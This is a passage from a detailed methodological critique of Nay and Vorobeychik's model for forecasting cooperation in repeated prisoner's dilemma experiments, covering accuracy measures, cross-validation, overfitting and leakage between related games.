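The second equation also adds separate effects for the player's move and the partner's move, with no interaction between them. It therefore cannot fully reproduce the pooled data, in which cooperation is especially likely when both have just cooperated. A logistic regression with only these two variables, fitted to the counts in the table, gives 94%, 40%, 43% and 3% instead of 97%, 31%, 33% and 5%. It overstates cooperation by more than nine points after rounds in which only one player cooperated. From a 50% start, it predicts 45% cooperation in round 2 instead of 41%. This error is noticeable, but much smaller than the error from a badly predicted first round.

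### The simpler models used for comparison

Nay and Vorobeychik compare the full model with three simpler forecasts, which help to show what each part contributes.

The "static" model predicts every round using only the variables in the first equation. These variables do not change during a match, so the model predicts a constant cooperation rate for each game. Its scores differ from the full model's even in round 1, which suggests that Nay and Vorobeychik estimated its coefficients from all rounds, not just first rounds.

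The "dynamic" model uses the second equation for every round, including the first. That equation depends partly on the previous round's moves, so Nay and Vorobeychik invent a round 0 in which each player cooperates with a probability of 50%, roughly the average in the data. In the test on single choices, assuming instead that both players cooperated in round 0 gave qualitatively the same results.

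The baseline is the average cooperation rate in the calibration games. Nay and Vorobeychik also test a competing model, functional experience-weighted attraction, in which players learn from the payoffs of past choices.

### What the model leaves out

Every simulated player uses the same two equations, but real people differ. In an experiment with computer opponents, *Facing the Grim Truth* found that some participants never cooperated and others always did. In a group made up only of such people, each player's last move would perfectly predict the next one. Fitted to this group, the second equation would produce a strong tendency to repeat the last move. The simulated matches could still look realistic, because simulated players who happened to defect first would mostly keep defecting.

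The difference matters more for predicting the effect of an intervention. The 68% figure above assumes that people who are made to cooperate in round 1 will then behave like people who chose to, but committed defectors would not. Differences between people may matter less for forecasting ordinary play. When Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder allowed two types of player in their own model, its forecasts of average cooperation barely improved.

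The second equation also uses only the previous round. It gives the same forecast for a player whose partner has defected once after nine rounds of cooperation as for one whose partner has defected in most rounds, if their last moves and the round number are the same. This probably harms the forecasts most in the five games with noise, since Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that people look further back when moves can go wrong by accident.

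An earlier model, from Nay's *Predicting Cooperation and Designing Institutions* (2014), used much more of the history. It used more than 60 variables to describe over 140,000 choices from five of the eight papers, including moves from several past rounds and what a player following Tit for Tat or Grim would do next. A combination of neural networks correctly predicted 90% of the choices in a held-out test set. The networks predicted each next choice from the real history before it, so the result does not show that the extra variables would improve a forecast from the rules alone.

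The model has no variable for experience, so it gives the same forecast for people's first match as for their thirtieth. But Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder found that first-round cooperation rises over a session when ΔRD is above 0.15 and falls when it is negative. If participants in a new experiment play many more matches than those in the calibration games did, the first equation's forecasts can be wrong even if it correctly describes how the rules affected people in the earlier games.

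## How well did it predict single choices, time paths and average cooperation?

In Nay and Vorobeychik's tests on held-out games, the full model scored best on six of the eight measures below. The static model, which gives the same forecast for every round, scored best on the two measures of average cooperation.

| Measure | Full | Static | Dynamic | Learning model (fEWA) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
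| First choices correct | 68% | 62% | 57% | 48% | 48% |
| Later choices correct | 86% | 68% | 85% | 62% | 62% |
| Log-likelihood, first choices | −656 | −668 | −846 | −748 | −761 |
| Log-likelihood, later choices | −1624 | −2945 | −1726 | −3108 | −3146 |
| Time paths: correlation | 0.755 | 0.709 | 0.713 | 0.241 | −0.697 |
| Time paths: RMSE | 0.149 | 0.154 | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.224 |
| Averages: correlation | 0.774 | 0.819 | 0.721 | 0.106 | −0.724 |
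| Averages: RMSE | 0.126 | 0.113 | 0.136 | 0.194 | 0.203 |

The first four rows are next-choice predictions, and the last four are predictions from the rules alone. The learning model barely beats the baseline, partly because it uses the payoffs but not the other rules.

### Accuracy and log-likelihood

Nay and Vorobeychik calculated accuracy by treating a predicted probability of cooperation above 50% as a guess of cooperation and one below 50% as a guess of defection. They then averaged the share of correct guesses over the thirty games, so a small experiment counts as much as a large one. The baseline and the learning model have the same accuracy in both rows, as they would if both predicted defection every time. Always predicting defection is right 62% of the time in later rounds, so the full model's 86% should be compared with that figure rather than with the 50% expected from random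 guessing.

Accuracy is a crude measure in the first round because everyone in a game gets the same forecast. If 60% of players cooperate, lowering the forecast probability of cooperation from 51% to 49% changes every guess from "cooperate" to "defect" and reduces accuracy from 60% to 40%. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) rejects accuracy for comparing models because it depends only on which action gets the highest probability.

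A model that gives everyone the same forecast also cannot come near 100% accuracy. A forecaster who knew the exact overall cooperation rate in each of the thirty games, but had to make the same guess for every choice in a game, would be right 69% of the time on average. First-round rates differ somewhat from overall rates, but the full model's 68% may be close to the limit for such a model.

The log-likelihood uses the probabilities themselves. For each choice, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what the player actually did. This is −0.36 for a probability of 70%, −0.69 for 50% and −2.30 for 10%, so confident mistakes cost the most. The log-likelihood is the sum over all choices, and a sum closer to zero is better. The figures in the table are averages per game, and the average game has about 1,087 first choices and 4,526 later ones, so the two rows are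 not comparable as they stand. Dividing by the number of choices and reversing the logarithm gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the real choice:

| | Full | Static | Dynamic | Learning model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 55% | 54% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Later choices | 70% | 52% | 68% | 50% | 50% |

Forecasting 50% every time would score 50% here. In the first round, the full model does only slightly better than that, and its lead over the static model almost disappears. The dynamic model does worse than 50% because it uses the invented moves of round 0 as if they were real, and so makes confident forecasts from information unrelated to the players.

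In later rounds, previous moves predict choices far better than the rules do, and the two models that use them score much higher than the static model. The full model's lead over the dynamic model is small but fairly consistent across the thirty games (p = 0.03 for accuracy and p < 0.001 for log-likelihood). Nay and Vorobeychik fitted the full model's second equation only to later rounds, while the dynamic model's single equation also has to fit first moves, which probably weakens its estimates of how people respond to actual previous moves. In the first round, the full model's lead over the static model is not significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07 and p = 0.31).

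d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023), in *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, argue that likelihood is suitable for fitting a model but not for reporting how good it is. Its size depends on the number of observations, and a perfect forecast has no fixed score. They recommend adding up the squared differences between the predicted and observed shares of each action. With only two actions, this sum is twice the squared error in the cooperation rate, so it ranks forecasts for a game in the same order as the squared errors that Nay and Vorobeychik used for averages.

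### What 86% accuracy means

Nay and Vorobeychik consider 86% remarkably good, given how noisy human behaviour is. But none of their comparison models uses only the previous round and ignores the rules of the game. One model of that kind predicts cooperation only after mutual cooperation, and another predicts that players will repeat their own last move. The table shows how often each would be right in Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's larger dataset.

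| Player's last move | Partner's last move | Choices | "Repeat your last move" is right | "Cooperate only after mutual cooperation" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 59,436 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Cooperate | Defect | 16,704 | 30.6% | 69.4% |
| Defect | Cooperate | 16,704 | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Defect | Defect | 74,624 | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| All | | 167,468 | 86.2% | 90.1% |

Both rules do well because four out of five choices follow a round in which the two players made the same move.

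The two datasets differ in that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's games all have random endings and no noise, which may make choices easier to predict. The calculation therefore shows that high next-choice accuracy is easy to obtain, but it doesn't show that either rule would match the full model on the thirty games.

In their online appendix, Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder report a similar benchmark that also counts the opening moves of matches. Predicting that people would repeat their previous action was right 84.6% of the time, and the learning models were right about 88% of the time. The most flexible method, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, did best at 90.9%, only about six points better than predicting repetition.

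The appendix also includes a model that did better than the repetition benchmark on likelihood but worse on accuracy. It used the same cooperation probabilities in every game, one for opening moves and one for each combination of previous moves. It was right 79.7% of the time, five percentage points less than the benchmark, but its average loss (the negative log-likelihood per choice) was 0.389, better than the benchmark's 0.429.

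*Data-Driven Dynamic Decision Models* draws on five of the eight papers whose games Nay and Vorobeychik used. It describes a computer search for the simple strategy that best predicts people's choices. The search selected a strategy that starts by cooperating and then cooperates only after both players have cooperated. This strategy correctly predicted 82% of the choices in a test set, compared with 77% for Tit for Tat and 72% for Grim.

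The full model's accuracy is 86% in later rounds and between 82% and 83% over all rounds, so it is at most about four points ahead of that strategy. The comparison is loose because the strategy's 82% comes from a random split of the choices, not from held-out games, though a strategy this simple has little room to overfit.

### Time paths and averages

When Nay and Vorobeychik gave the full model only the rules, its forecasts of average cooperation typically missed by about 13 percentage points (RMSE 0.126), compared with 20 for the baseline.

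The static model predicted average cooperation better than the full model, removing 69% of the baseline's mean squared error compared with 61%. The full model did better on time paths, where it removed 56% and the static model 53%. One likely reason for the static model's advantage on averages is that it forecasts the level of cooperation directly, whereas the full model simulates each match round by round, so errors in its two equations can build up.

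Neither difference is statistically significant. Nay and Vorobeychik compared the models' squared errors game by game for averages and round by round for time paths. The full model was significantly better than the baseline and the learning model on both, but significantly better than the dynamic model only on averages. The tests probably overstate the evidence on time paths because they treat all 212 errors as independent, although a forecast that is too low in round 2 will usually be too low in round 3.

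Thirty games are also too few to separate models that perform so similarly. By a standard calculation, the 95% confidence interval for the full model's correlation of 0.774 runs from about 0.57 to 0.89, which includes the static model's 0.819.

Unlike RMSE, correlation equals 1 if the forecasts rise and fall in exact proportion to the observed rates, even if every forecast is far too low. Nay and Vorobeychik highlight their forecast for one of the noisy games, in which people cooperated 59% of the time overall. The model predicted the opening cooperation rate almost exactly, and its forecasts for the next seven rounds were perfectly correlated with the observed rates. That correlation doesn't measure how far the forecasts were from the observed rates in those rounds.

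A model can also get most of its score on time paths by predicting each game's level of cooperation correctly, without predicting any change over time. The static model forecasts a flat line for every game, yet its correlation with the 212 observed rates is 0.709, and its RMSE is only half a percentage point higher than the full model's. Since a flat line can match only the differences between games, those differences must account for at least half of the variation in the observed rates (0.709² = 0.50).

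The paths cover at most eight rounds. Five of the games last exactly ten rounds, so the test leaves out the last two, when a known ending should matter most. This favours the full model, which cannot produce a sudden collapse in cooperation just before the end.

### Why the baseline has a negative correlation

The baseline's correlation is about −0.7 for both time paths and averages. Leave-one-out averaging alone can make the correlation negative, because the higher a game's cooperation rate, the lower the average of the other games. For example, if three games have cooperation rates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, their forecasts are 0.65, 0.5 and 0.35, and the correlation is −1.

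Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, show that this happens with any data. If N values have a mean of μ, leaving out one value y gives an average of

(Nμ − y)/(N − 1)

This average falls linearly as y rises, so its correlation with the left-out values is exactly −1. Nay and Vorobeychik report a correlation of −0.724 for averages, probably because they averaged over choices rather than games. Removing a large experiment would then shift the average more than removing a small one, so the forecasts would no longer lie on a straight line.

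The shifts are tiny: if all thirty games counted equally, the baseline's forecasts would range only from 39.6% to 41.9%. They hardly change the RMSE, but they can strongly affect the correlation, which doesn't depend on how widely the forecasts vary. Comparing the full model's correlation of 0.774 with the baseline's −0.724 therefore exaggerates the full model's advantage. It is fairer to compare 0.774 with zero, the correlation expected from forecasts that contain no information.

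The same bias can lower the scores of other models whose forecasts stay close to the calibration data's average. When Austin and colleagues used leave-one-out testing on logistic regression with random data, the average score was 0.23 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The full and static models should be little affected by this bias, because the rules of the game move their forecasts far from the average. The learning model's errors are close to the baseline's, which suggests its forecasts vary less, so its correlations may be somewhat too low.

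### Which experimental findings the forecasts reproduced

Experimenters often care more about whether changing the rules raises or lowers cooperation than about the exact cooperation rate. Nay and Vorobeychik therefore checked their held-out forecasts against the main findings of six of the eight papers. Those six cover 28 games. The other two contribute only one game each, so they offer no comparison between games.

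| Experiment | Finding | Did the forecasts agree? |
|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó and Fréchette | More cooperation with a higher δ and with favourable payoffs | Yes |
| Dal Bó | More cooperation with a higher δ, a random ending and favourable payoffs | Yes |
| Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber | More cooperation with favourable payoffs | Yes |
| Friedman and Oprea | More cooperation with favourable payoffs | Yes |
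| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | Less cooperation with random payoffs, presented as gains | Yes |
| Kunreuther and colleagues | Less cooperation with random payoffs, presented as losses | Predicted gap much too small |

The forecasts also matched Dal Bó's finding that cooperation falls more during a match if the length is fixed.

In the experiment by Kunreuther and colleagues, random payoffs lowered cooperation by 26 points, but the model predicted only a marginal difference. The calibration data included a similar drop, from Bereby-Meyer and Roth's experiment. But that was the only game available to estimate the *risk* coefficient, so the coefficient reflects everything unusual about that game, not just its random payoffs. It is therefore probably a poor guide to the effect of random payoffs in another experiment.

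Getting the direction right is also easier in this test than it would be for a new experiment, because Nay and Vorobeychik held out one game at a time and kept the other games from the same experiment in the calibration data. For example, they predicted each of Dal Bó's eight games with a model fitted partly to the other seven.

### When a good average hides a wrong distribution

A model's accuracy on individual choices can differ from its accuracy on the group's cooperation rate. In *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks*, Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi (2022) selected 8,257 sequences of nine moves from the same 168,386 choices. They compared a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier rounds, with two simpler models. One of these, an autoregression, greatly overestimated the cooperation rate, although its mean squared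 error on individual choices was 0.18, not far above the network's 0.12.

Lin and colleagues also report an error of 0.75 for a logistic regression based on Nay and Vorobeychik's, which they describe as good at predicting the overall rate but poor at predicting individuals. That error is hard to reconcile with 86% accuracy. Forecasting 50% every time would give a squared error of only 0.25, so the two teams probably ran or scored the model differently. Lin and colleagues also split the sequences at random instead of holding out whole games.

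*Empirical Agent Based Models of Cooperation in Public Goods Games* (Wunder, Suri and Watts, 2013) provides a clearer example. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. Contributions benefit the group but leave the contributor worse off. The data came from online games in which 24 players each had five neighbours in a network. In each of ten rounds, players received 10 points and chose how many to share with their neighbours. Some games included computer-controlled players that always contributed everything or nothing.

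One model that Wunder and colleagues fitted uses three parameters to predict a player's next contribution from the player's own last contribution and the neighbours' average, with less weight on the neighbours as the end of the game approaches. On games left out of the fitting, its RMSE for individual contributions was 2.18 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Wunder and colleagues then fitted the model separately to each player, and the predicted average contributions were hard to distinguish from the real ones on a graph.

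Most people usually contributed either 0 or 10 rather than an amount close to the average, and more of them gave 0 over the ten rounds. Real players tended to drop suddenly from a high contribution to a very low one, while the model's generous players reduced their contributions gradually. As a result, many simulated contributions fell in the middle of the range, where there were few real ones.

Wunder and colleagues measured this mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the predicted and real distributions are identical and increases the more they differ. The three-parameter model's divergence averaged 1.83 over the four versions of the experiment.

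They then turned the predicted contribution into a set of probabilities. Suppose a player gave 10 points last time and the original model predicts 8. In the new version, the player gives 10 again with a probability of about 80% and otherwise usually gives nothing, with a small chance of a random contribution between 1 and 10. The expected contribution is still 8, but the simulated players now change their contributions abruptly, as real people do.

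| Model | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| Original three-parameter model | 1.83 |
| Version with probabilities | 0.48 |
| Simple version that ignores the neighbours | 0.59 |
| Experience-weighted attraction (a learning model) | 1.12 |

The simple version repeats the last contribution with a fixed probability. It scores nearly as well as the best model, so most of the improvement came from allowing sudden jumps.

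RMSE can favour the worse description of behaviour. If a player gives 10 points 80% of the time and 0 otherwise, a forecast of 8 is never right but has an RMSE of 4 points. Simulated moves drawn from the correct probabilities have an RMSE of 5.7 points, because each wrong move misses by 10. Wunder and colleagues left out RMSE when they compared the probabilistic models.

In the prisoner's dilemma there are only two possible moves, so the cooperation rate in a round fully describes the distribution of single choices, but it does not describe whole matches. A rate of 50% in every round could mean that half the pairs always cooperate and the other half always defect, or that every player tosses a coin each time. The static model can only produce the second pattern. The full model can produce lasting differences between pairs because its simulated players respond to the previous round. Nay and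 Vorobeychik did not measure whether it produces the right number of fully cooperative matches. But the full model is the better choice for predicting how many pairs will sustain cooperation, even though the static model's forecasts of average cooperation were slightly more accurate.

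## How many calibration games were needed, and was there overfitting?

In a preprint, Nay and Vorobeychik concluded that their model can predict behaviour in many different games "using only a few such structures for calibrating the model". The published version omits the words "a few". The main test could not have shown that a few games are enough, because every forecast came from a model fitted to 29 of the 30 games. Nay and Vorobeychik repeated the cross-validation with fewer folds to see how much the number of games matters.

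### From folds to numbers of games

With K folds, each fit uses 30 − 30/K games. The last column of the table gives the chance that random assignment puts the only two games with random payoffs in the same fold.

| Folds | Calibration games | Games held out together | Chance of holding out both random-payoff games together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 29 | 1 | 0% |
| 10 | 27 | 3 | 7% |
| 5 | 24 | 6 | 17% |
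| 3 | 20 | 10 | 31% |
| 2 | 15 | 15 | 48% |

Nay and Vorobeychik report this test only for time paths, and compare the full model only with the baseline and the learning model. The full model had a lower RMSE and a higher correlation than both when there were more than two folds, but with only two, its performance could deteriorate, depending on which games fell into which half. The baseline's correlation was easy to beat, because leaving games out makes it negative.

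The evidence therefore supports calibration with about twenty games. Those twenty were also drawn at random from the same eight papers as the held-out games, so they usually included games very similar to the held-out ones.

The problems with two folds may be partly due to a lack of variation in the calibration games. If both random-payoff games are in the held-out half, the *risk* variable is 0 in every calibration game, so its coefficient cannot be estimated. The forecasts for those two games then cannot account for the random payoffs.

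A handful of games could not determine this model's coefficients. The first-round equation has ten, and five games supply only five first-round cooperation rates. Infinitely many sets of coefficients would match those rates equally well but give different forecasts for a sixth game. A researcher with so few games would need a simpler equation or outside information about the coefficients.

A learning curve would show more directly how many calibration games are needed. The researcher would draw many random sets of 12, 15, 20 and 25 games, fit the model to each set, forecast cooperation in games outside that set, and plot the average error against the number of calibration games.

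### Why 168,386 choices count as thirty games

The number of choices is a poor measure of how much we can learn about the rules from the data. A player's own last move varies from choice to choice within a game, so all 135,772 later choices help to estimate its coefficient. The payoffs and δ are fixed within a game, so another ten thousand choices from the same game would give a more precise estimate of its cooperation rate but no information about cooperation at a different δ.

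The thirty games are less varied than they seem, because the continuation probability takes only four values and the games contain at most 16 different pairs of payoff ratios.

Games with nearly the same rules can also have quite different cooperation rates. Andreoni and Miller's game and Bereby-Meyer and Roth's game with deterministic payoffs both last exactly ten rounds and have almost equal values of r2 (0.583 and 0.59). Andreoni and Miller's game has the more favourable r1 (0.25 compared with 0.18), yet its cooperation rate was 43%, compared with 60% in Bereby-Meyer and Roth's. The seven variables do not include the cause of this difference, which could be the participants, the instructions or the amount of practice.

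Statisticians allow for such differences by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent choices that would give an equally precise estimate. For n choices divided equally among games with m choices each, it is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the share of the variance in single choices that comes from unexplained differences between games. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and cooperation averages about 50%. The variance of a single choice is then about 0.25, and ρ is about 0.10²/0.25 = 0.04.

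There are 32,614 first-round choices, or about 1,087 per game. They give an estimate of the average level of cooperation only as precise as about 730 independent choices would. Doubling the number of choices in each game would raise this equivalent number to about 740, while doubling the number of games would raise it to about 1,470.

Ordinary logistic regression treats every choice as independent, so in this example its standard error for the average would be almost seven times too small. A coefficient for a game variable can therefore look far more certain than data from thirty games justify. This does not invalidate the prediction errors on held-out games, which come from comparing forecasts with observed rates.

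### How a good fit to thirty games can miss the next one

A regression with 29 variables and a constant can match any thirty cooperation rates exactly, even if the variables are random numbers, but its forecast for a thirty-first game would then be worthless. The first-round equation has nine terms besides its constant. A linear regression on nine random variables would explain 31% (9/29) of the variation in thirty cooperation rates on average.

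The problem remains when the variables are meaningful. Suppose cooperation really does depend on nine variables in a linear way, but each game also departs from that pattern, with a standard deviation of 10 points, for reasons that the variables do not record. If the variables follow a normal distribution, the expected squared errors with n calibration games, in squared percentage points, are

- on the calibration games: 100 × (n − 10)/n
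- on a new game: 100 × (n + 1)(n − 2)/(n(n − 11))

The square roots of these formulas give the typical errors:

| Calibration games | Error on those games | Error on a new game |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 8.1 points | 12.5 points |
| 27 | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| 24 | 7.6 | 13.3 |
| 20 | 7.1 | 14.5 |
| 15 | 5.8 | 18.6 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 32.9 |

A forecaster who knew the true coefficients would miss by 10 points. With fewer calibration games, the regression seems to fit better but forecasts worse, because its coefficients increasingly reflect chance features of those particular games.

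The pattern resembles the fold test result. Forecasts get worse slowly as the number of calibration games falls from 29 to 20, then sharply at 15, where the error is close to the 20 points by which the baseline missed average cooperation. The real variables are much less evenly spread than the formulas assume, so the table illustrates the problem but does not estimate the error of Nay and Vorobeychik's model.

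The model must have overfitted to some extent, as any regression with ten coefficients and 29 games would. The held-out scores already include the resulting loss of accuracy, and the full model still forecast average cooperation much better than the baseline.

Another check in the paper gives weaker evidence. Nay and Vorobeychik compared the observed and predicted rates at which people cooperated after cooperating in the previous round, and found a correlation of 0.74 across the thirty games. They describe this comparison after refitting the model to all the data, so it seems to measure fit rather than prediction. The second equation has ten terms that depend only on the game's rules. Fitting ten meaningless variables directly to thirty rates would typically give a correlation of about 0.6.

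### The case for leaving out one game at a time

Nay and Vorobeychik chose leave-one-out testing because the result of a single random split depends on which games fall into the test set. Averaging over many splits reduces this dependence. They also note that leave-one-out testing has lower bias than testing with fewer folds, but its estimates can have higher variance.

The bias arises because the researcher fits the final model to all thirty games, while cross-validation uses models fitted to fewer. In the idealised regression above, a model fitted to thirty games would have an error of 12.3 points on a new game. Leave-one-out testing would estimate that error at 12.5 points on average, three folds at 14.5, and two folds at 18.6. Using few folds therefore overstates the final model's error.

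The variance can be higher in leave-one-out testing because the fitted models are so similar. Any two calibration sets share 28 of their 29 games, so an unusual game affects almost all the fits in the same way. With three folds, two calibration sets share only 10 of their 20 games, but the result also depends on how the researcher happens to assign games to folds. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder reduced this dependence by repeating their ten-fold test with ten different assignments.

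With only thirty games, leave-one-out testing is a reasonable way to estimate the error on another game of the same kind from the same group of laboratories. The estimate has low bias for such games but not for games from new laboratories, because the calibration games usually include others from the same experiment as the held-out game.

### Games that share a laboratory and participants

For 28 of the 30 games, the calibration set contains at least one other game from the same paper. Some games from the same paper also share participants.

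In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó describes eight sessions with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The payoff table and the type of ending stayed the same throughout a session, but the length of the game changed. In sessions with a random ending, for example, the same people played at δ = 0, 1/2 and 3/4. Half the sessions used this order and half the reverse, to control for effects of one game on the next.

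Without the single-round games, four pairs of games remain in Nay and Vorobeychik's data. In each pair, the same 84 to 114 people played both games. Holding out the δ = 3/4 game therefore leaves the same people's choices at δ = 1/2 in the calibration data. Everyone had also played another game before the δ = 1/2 game, because it came second in both orders.

The overlap in participants is even greater in *A Continuous Dilemma* (Friedman and Oprea, 2012). About forty people in the eight-step sessions played all four payoff tables in random order. Each person played each table eight times, making 64 choices per game. At least 12 of the thirty games therefore share participants with another game.

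The original researchers had good reasons for having the same people play several games. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) contrasts within-subject designs, which observe each person under several conditions, with the traditional approach of assigning each person to one condition. Comparing people with themselves removes many personal differences from the measured effect of a rule. In a forecasting test, however, this design means that the held-out game has no new players.

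Leakage occurs when information about the test data reaches the model during fitting. Here it can occur even if the model has no variable for the laboratory. For example, all eight of Dal Bó's games have r1 = 0.33, and all four fixed-length games shorter than eight rounds are his. Because of such patterns, the fitted coefficients can reproduce the level of cooperation in his sessions.

Friedman and Oprea's sessions were also unusual in that the computer chose both players' starting moves at random, and each move stood until the player changed it. None of Nay and Vorobeychik's variables describes this rule, but the *continuous* variable can absorb its effect because it marks only Friedman and Oprea's four games.

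Related games can improve a forecast even when it ignores the games' rules. Forecasting each of Dal Bó's games from the average of his other seven gives an RMSE of 10 points, compared with 19 points using the average of all 29 other games. In this case, knowing which laboratory ran the experiment nearly halves the error.

The advantage disappears over all 28 games that have a related game from the same paper. Both methods miss by about 20 points there, because many experimenters chose rules that would make cooperation differ widely between games. Leakage could therefore have improved some of the full model's forecasts considerably and others very little. We can't separate the effect of leakage from that of the rules using the published scores.

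Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder's ten-fold test has the same weakness. Their sessions represent only 47 combinations of paper and game parameters, so the calibration data usually include another session from the same paper with the same parameters as the held-out session.

### What leave-one-study-out testing would show

Leave-one-study-out testing holds out every game from one paper, fits the model to the other papers, and repeats this for each paper. It imitates the situation of a researcher who wants a forecast for a laboratory that has supplied no data. For Nay and Vorobeychik's collection, it would require eight rounds of fitting:

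| Paper held out | Games left | What the remaining games would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni and Miller | 29 | No rule found only in this paper |
| Duffy and Ochs | 29 | The only game with a random ending and δ = 0.9 |
| Bereby-Meyer and Roth | 28 | One of the two games with random payoffs |
| Kunreuther and colleagues | 28 | One of the two games with random payoffs |
| Friedman and Oprea | 26 | All games with *continuous* = 1, and the two lowest values of r1 |
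| Dal Bó and Fréchette | 24 | The lowest and highest values of r2 |
| Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber | 24 | All games with noise |
| Dal Bó | 22 | All fixed-length games shorter than eight rounds |

In several rows, the test would change the games' rules as well as the laboratory. Without Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber's games, for instance, the model would have to forecast noisy games as if they had no noise. A large error there might come from the missing rule, from differences between laboratories, or from both. The fairest comparison would take only the games whose rules the other papers cover and compare their errors with those from leaving out one game at a time. If the errors were similar, leakage would be a minor concern.

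Nay and Vorobeychik's paper does not include this test. Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder split their larger collection by session and by range of ΔRD, but not by paper. Dal Bó and Fréchette come closest in their *Robustness Tables*, where they repeat their survey's analysis with a separate constant for each paper, and also with each combination of paper and treatment counted as one observation. These methods address differences between laboratories and the inflated sample size, but they do not predict cooperation in an unseen paper, whose constant would be unknown.

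Anyone could now run the test on the thirty games. The public data set *NV_games* contains all 168,386 choices and labels each with its source paper and game. It does not list a participant identifier, so a test that keeps each person's choices together would require the original files. This is possible for Dal Bó's experiment, because his *Description of data and command files* lists a unique number for each participant, along with variables for the part of the session and the order of the games.

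Andrews and colleagues proposed a general measure for data that come in groups, or domains. Liang describes this "transfer error" as the error of a method fitted in one randomly drawn domain and tested in another. With data from several domains, a researcher can calculate a confidence interval for the error in a new one. The basic version assumes that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. An extended version allows limited departures from this assumption.

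Treating each paper as a domain would suit the prisoner's dilemma data, but eight papers can give only a rough answer. If nine laboratories are exchangeable and a fixed model forecasts all of them, the ninth has a one-in-nine chance of having the largest error. Even eight accurate forecasts would therefore leave considerable doubt about the next laboratory.

### Choices made before the split

Holding out data protects the coefficients from overfitting, but not the decisions researchers make when they can see all the data. Researchers choose the variables, the interactions and the form of the equation, and may try several versions before settling on one.

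Suppose a researcher tries 20 models that all have a true RMSE of 13 points on new games. With thirty test games, each measured RMSE would have a standard error of about 1.7 points. If the models' errors were independent, the best of the 20 would have a measured RMSE of only about 10 points, which understates its true error by 3 points. Real models tend to fail on the same games, so the understatement would usually be smaller, but it could still exceed the 1.3-point difference between the full and static models' errors in predicting average cooperation.

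Nay and Vorobeychik give reasons for including their interaction terms that do not depend on the results, so they are less likely to have found the terms by searching through many alternatives. But they do not say how many versions they tried, and Nay had already modelled data from five of the eight papers in 2014, so they designed the model with some knowledge of the test data.

Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder explain in their online appendix that theory motivated two of their five groups of games, but that they used the data to decide how to subdivide the games with positive ΔRD. They later held out the same groups to test forecasts on a different range of games. The group boundaries are not part of the learning model's equations, so using the data to draw them probably had little effect on the model's score, but different groups would have made a somewhat different test.

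Nested cross-validation corrects for choices that a researcher can write down as a procedure. For the thirty games, it would work as follows:

1. Set aside one game and do not use it in any decision.
2. Compare the candidate equations by cross-validation within the other 29 games.
3. Fit the winning equation to all 29 games and forecast the game set aside.
4. Repeat this for each of the thirty games and average the errors.

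With 20 candidate equations, this takes 20 × 29 × 30 = 17,400 fits for the comparisons and another 30 for the forecasts. Logistic regressions are quick to fit, so this would take little computing time. It is fine for the winning equation to differ between rounds, because the final error measures the whole procedure of selecting and fitting a model. Both the comparison in step 2 and the final test should keep each paper's games together to prevent leakage between related games.

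Liang describes a simpler version for large data sets, which splits the data into one part for fitting, a validation set for choosing between settings, and a test set for the final score. Thirty games are too few to split this way, because each part would contain very few games. Neither method can correct for a choice a researcher made after seeing all thirty results.

Preregistration limits such choices by fixing the equations, the test games and the measure of error in a dated public document before anyone sees the test results. It offers little protection when the test data are already published, because the researcher may know the cooperation rates.

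A test set collected after the model is final avoids this problem, as long as the researchers do not revise the model in response to the results. The 58 sessions that Fudenberg and Karreskog Rehbinder added from papers published in 2019 and 2020 could be such a test set for the 2016 model. They all have random endings and no noise, so they would test the model's forecasts only for that kind of game.

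## Which features of a game does the fitted model say raise cooperation?

Nay and Vorobeychik also used their model to estimate which rules would raise cooperation most. They could not read this from the coefficients alone, because each rule appears in both equations, some rules interact, and a change in the first round affects later ones. So they refitted the model to all thirty games, simulated thousands of invented games, and measured how strongly predicted cooperation depended on each rule. It depended most on the continuation probability δ and the payoff ratio r2. The evidence is much better for δ than for r2.

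### How the ranking works

To choose the invented games, Nay and Vorobeychik used Latin hypercube sampling, a method that Marino, Hogue and colleagues (2008) explain in *A methodology for performing global uncertainty and sensitivity analysis in systems biology*. It divides each variable's range into as many equally likely intervals as there are games to simulate, and draws one value from each interval. With five games and δ between 0.45 and 0.95, one game would have δ between 0.45 and 0.55, another between 0.55 and 0.65, and so on. The method then combines the values of the different variables at random. This covers each variable's whole range with fewer simulations than simple random draws would need.

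| Variable | Invented games | The thirty real games |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | 0 to 1, but always below r2 | 0.11 to 0.61 |
| r2 | 0 to 1 | 0.53 to 0.95 |
| δ | 0.45 to 0.95 | 0.5 to 0.9 |
| error | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.125 |
| infinite, risk | 0 or 1, equally likely | 0 or 1 |

They then ranked the variables by partial rank correlation. For r2, the calculation is:

1. Replace every value with its rank among the simulated games, for all the variables and for predicted cooperation.
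2. Use a linear regression to predict each game's r2 rank from its ranks on the other variables, and keep the errors.
3. Predict each game's cooperation rank from the same other variables, and keep those errors too.
4. Calculate the correlation between the two sets of errors.

The result lies between −1 and 1. It measures how consistently cooperation rises or falls with r2 after removing the linear effects of the other variables. Because it uses ranks, it also works for curved relationships, as long as they don't change direction.

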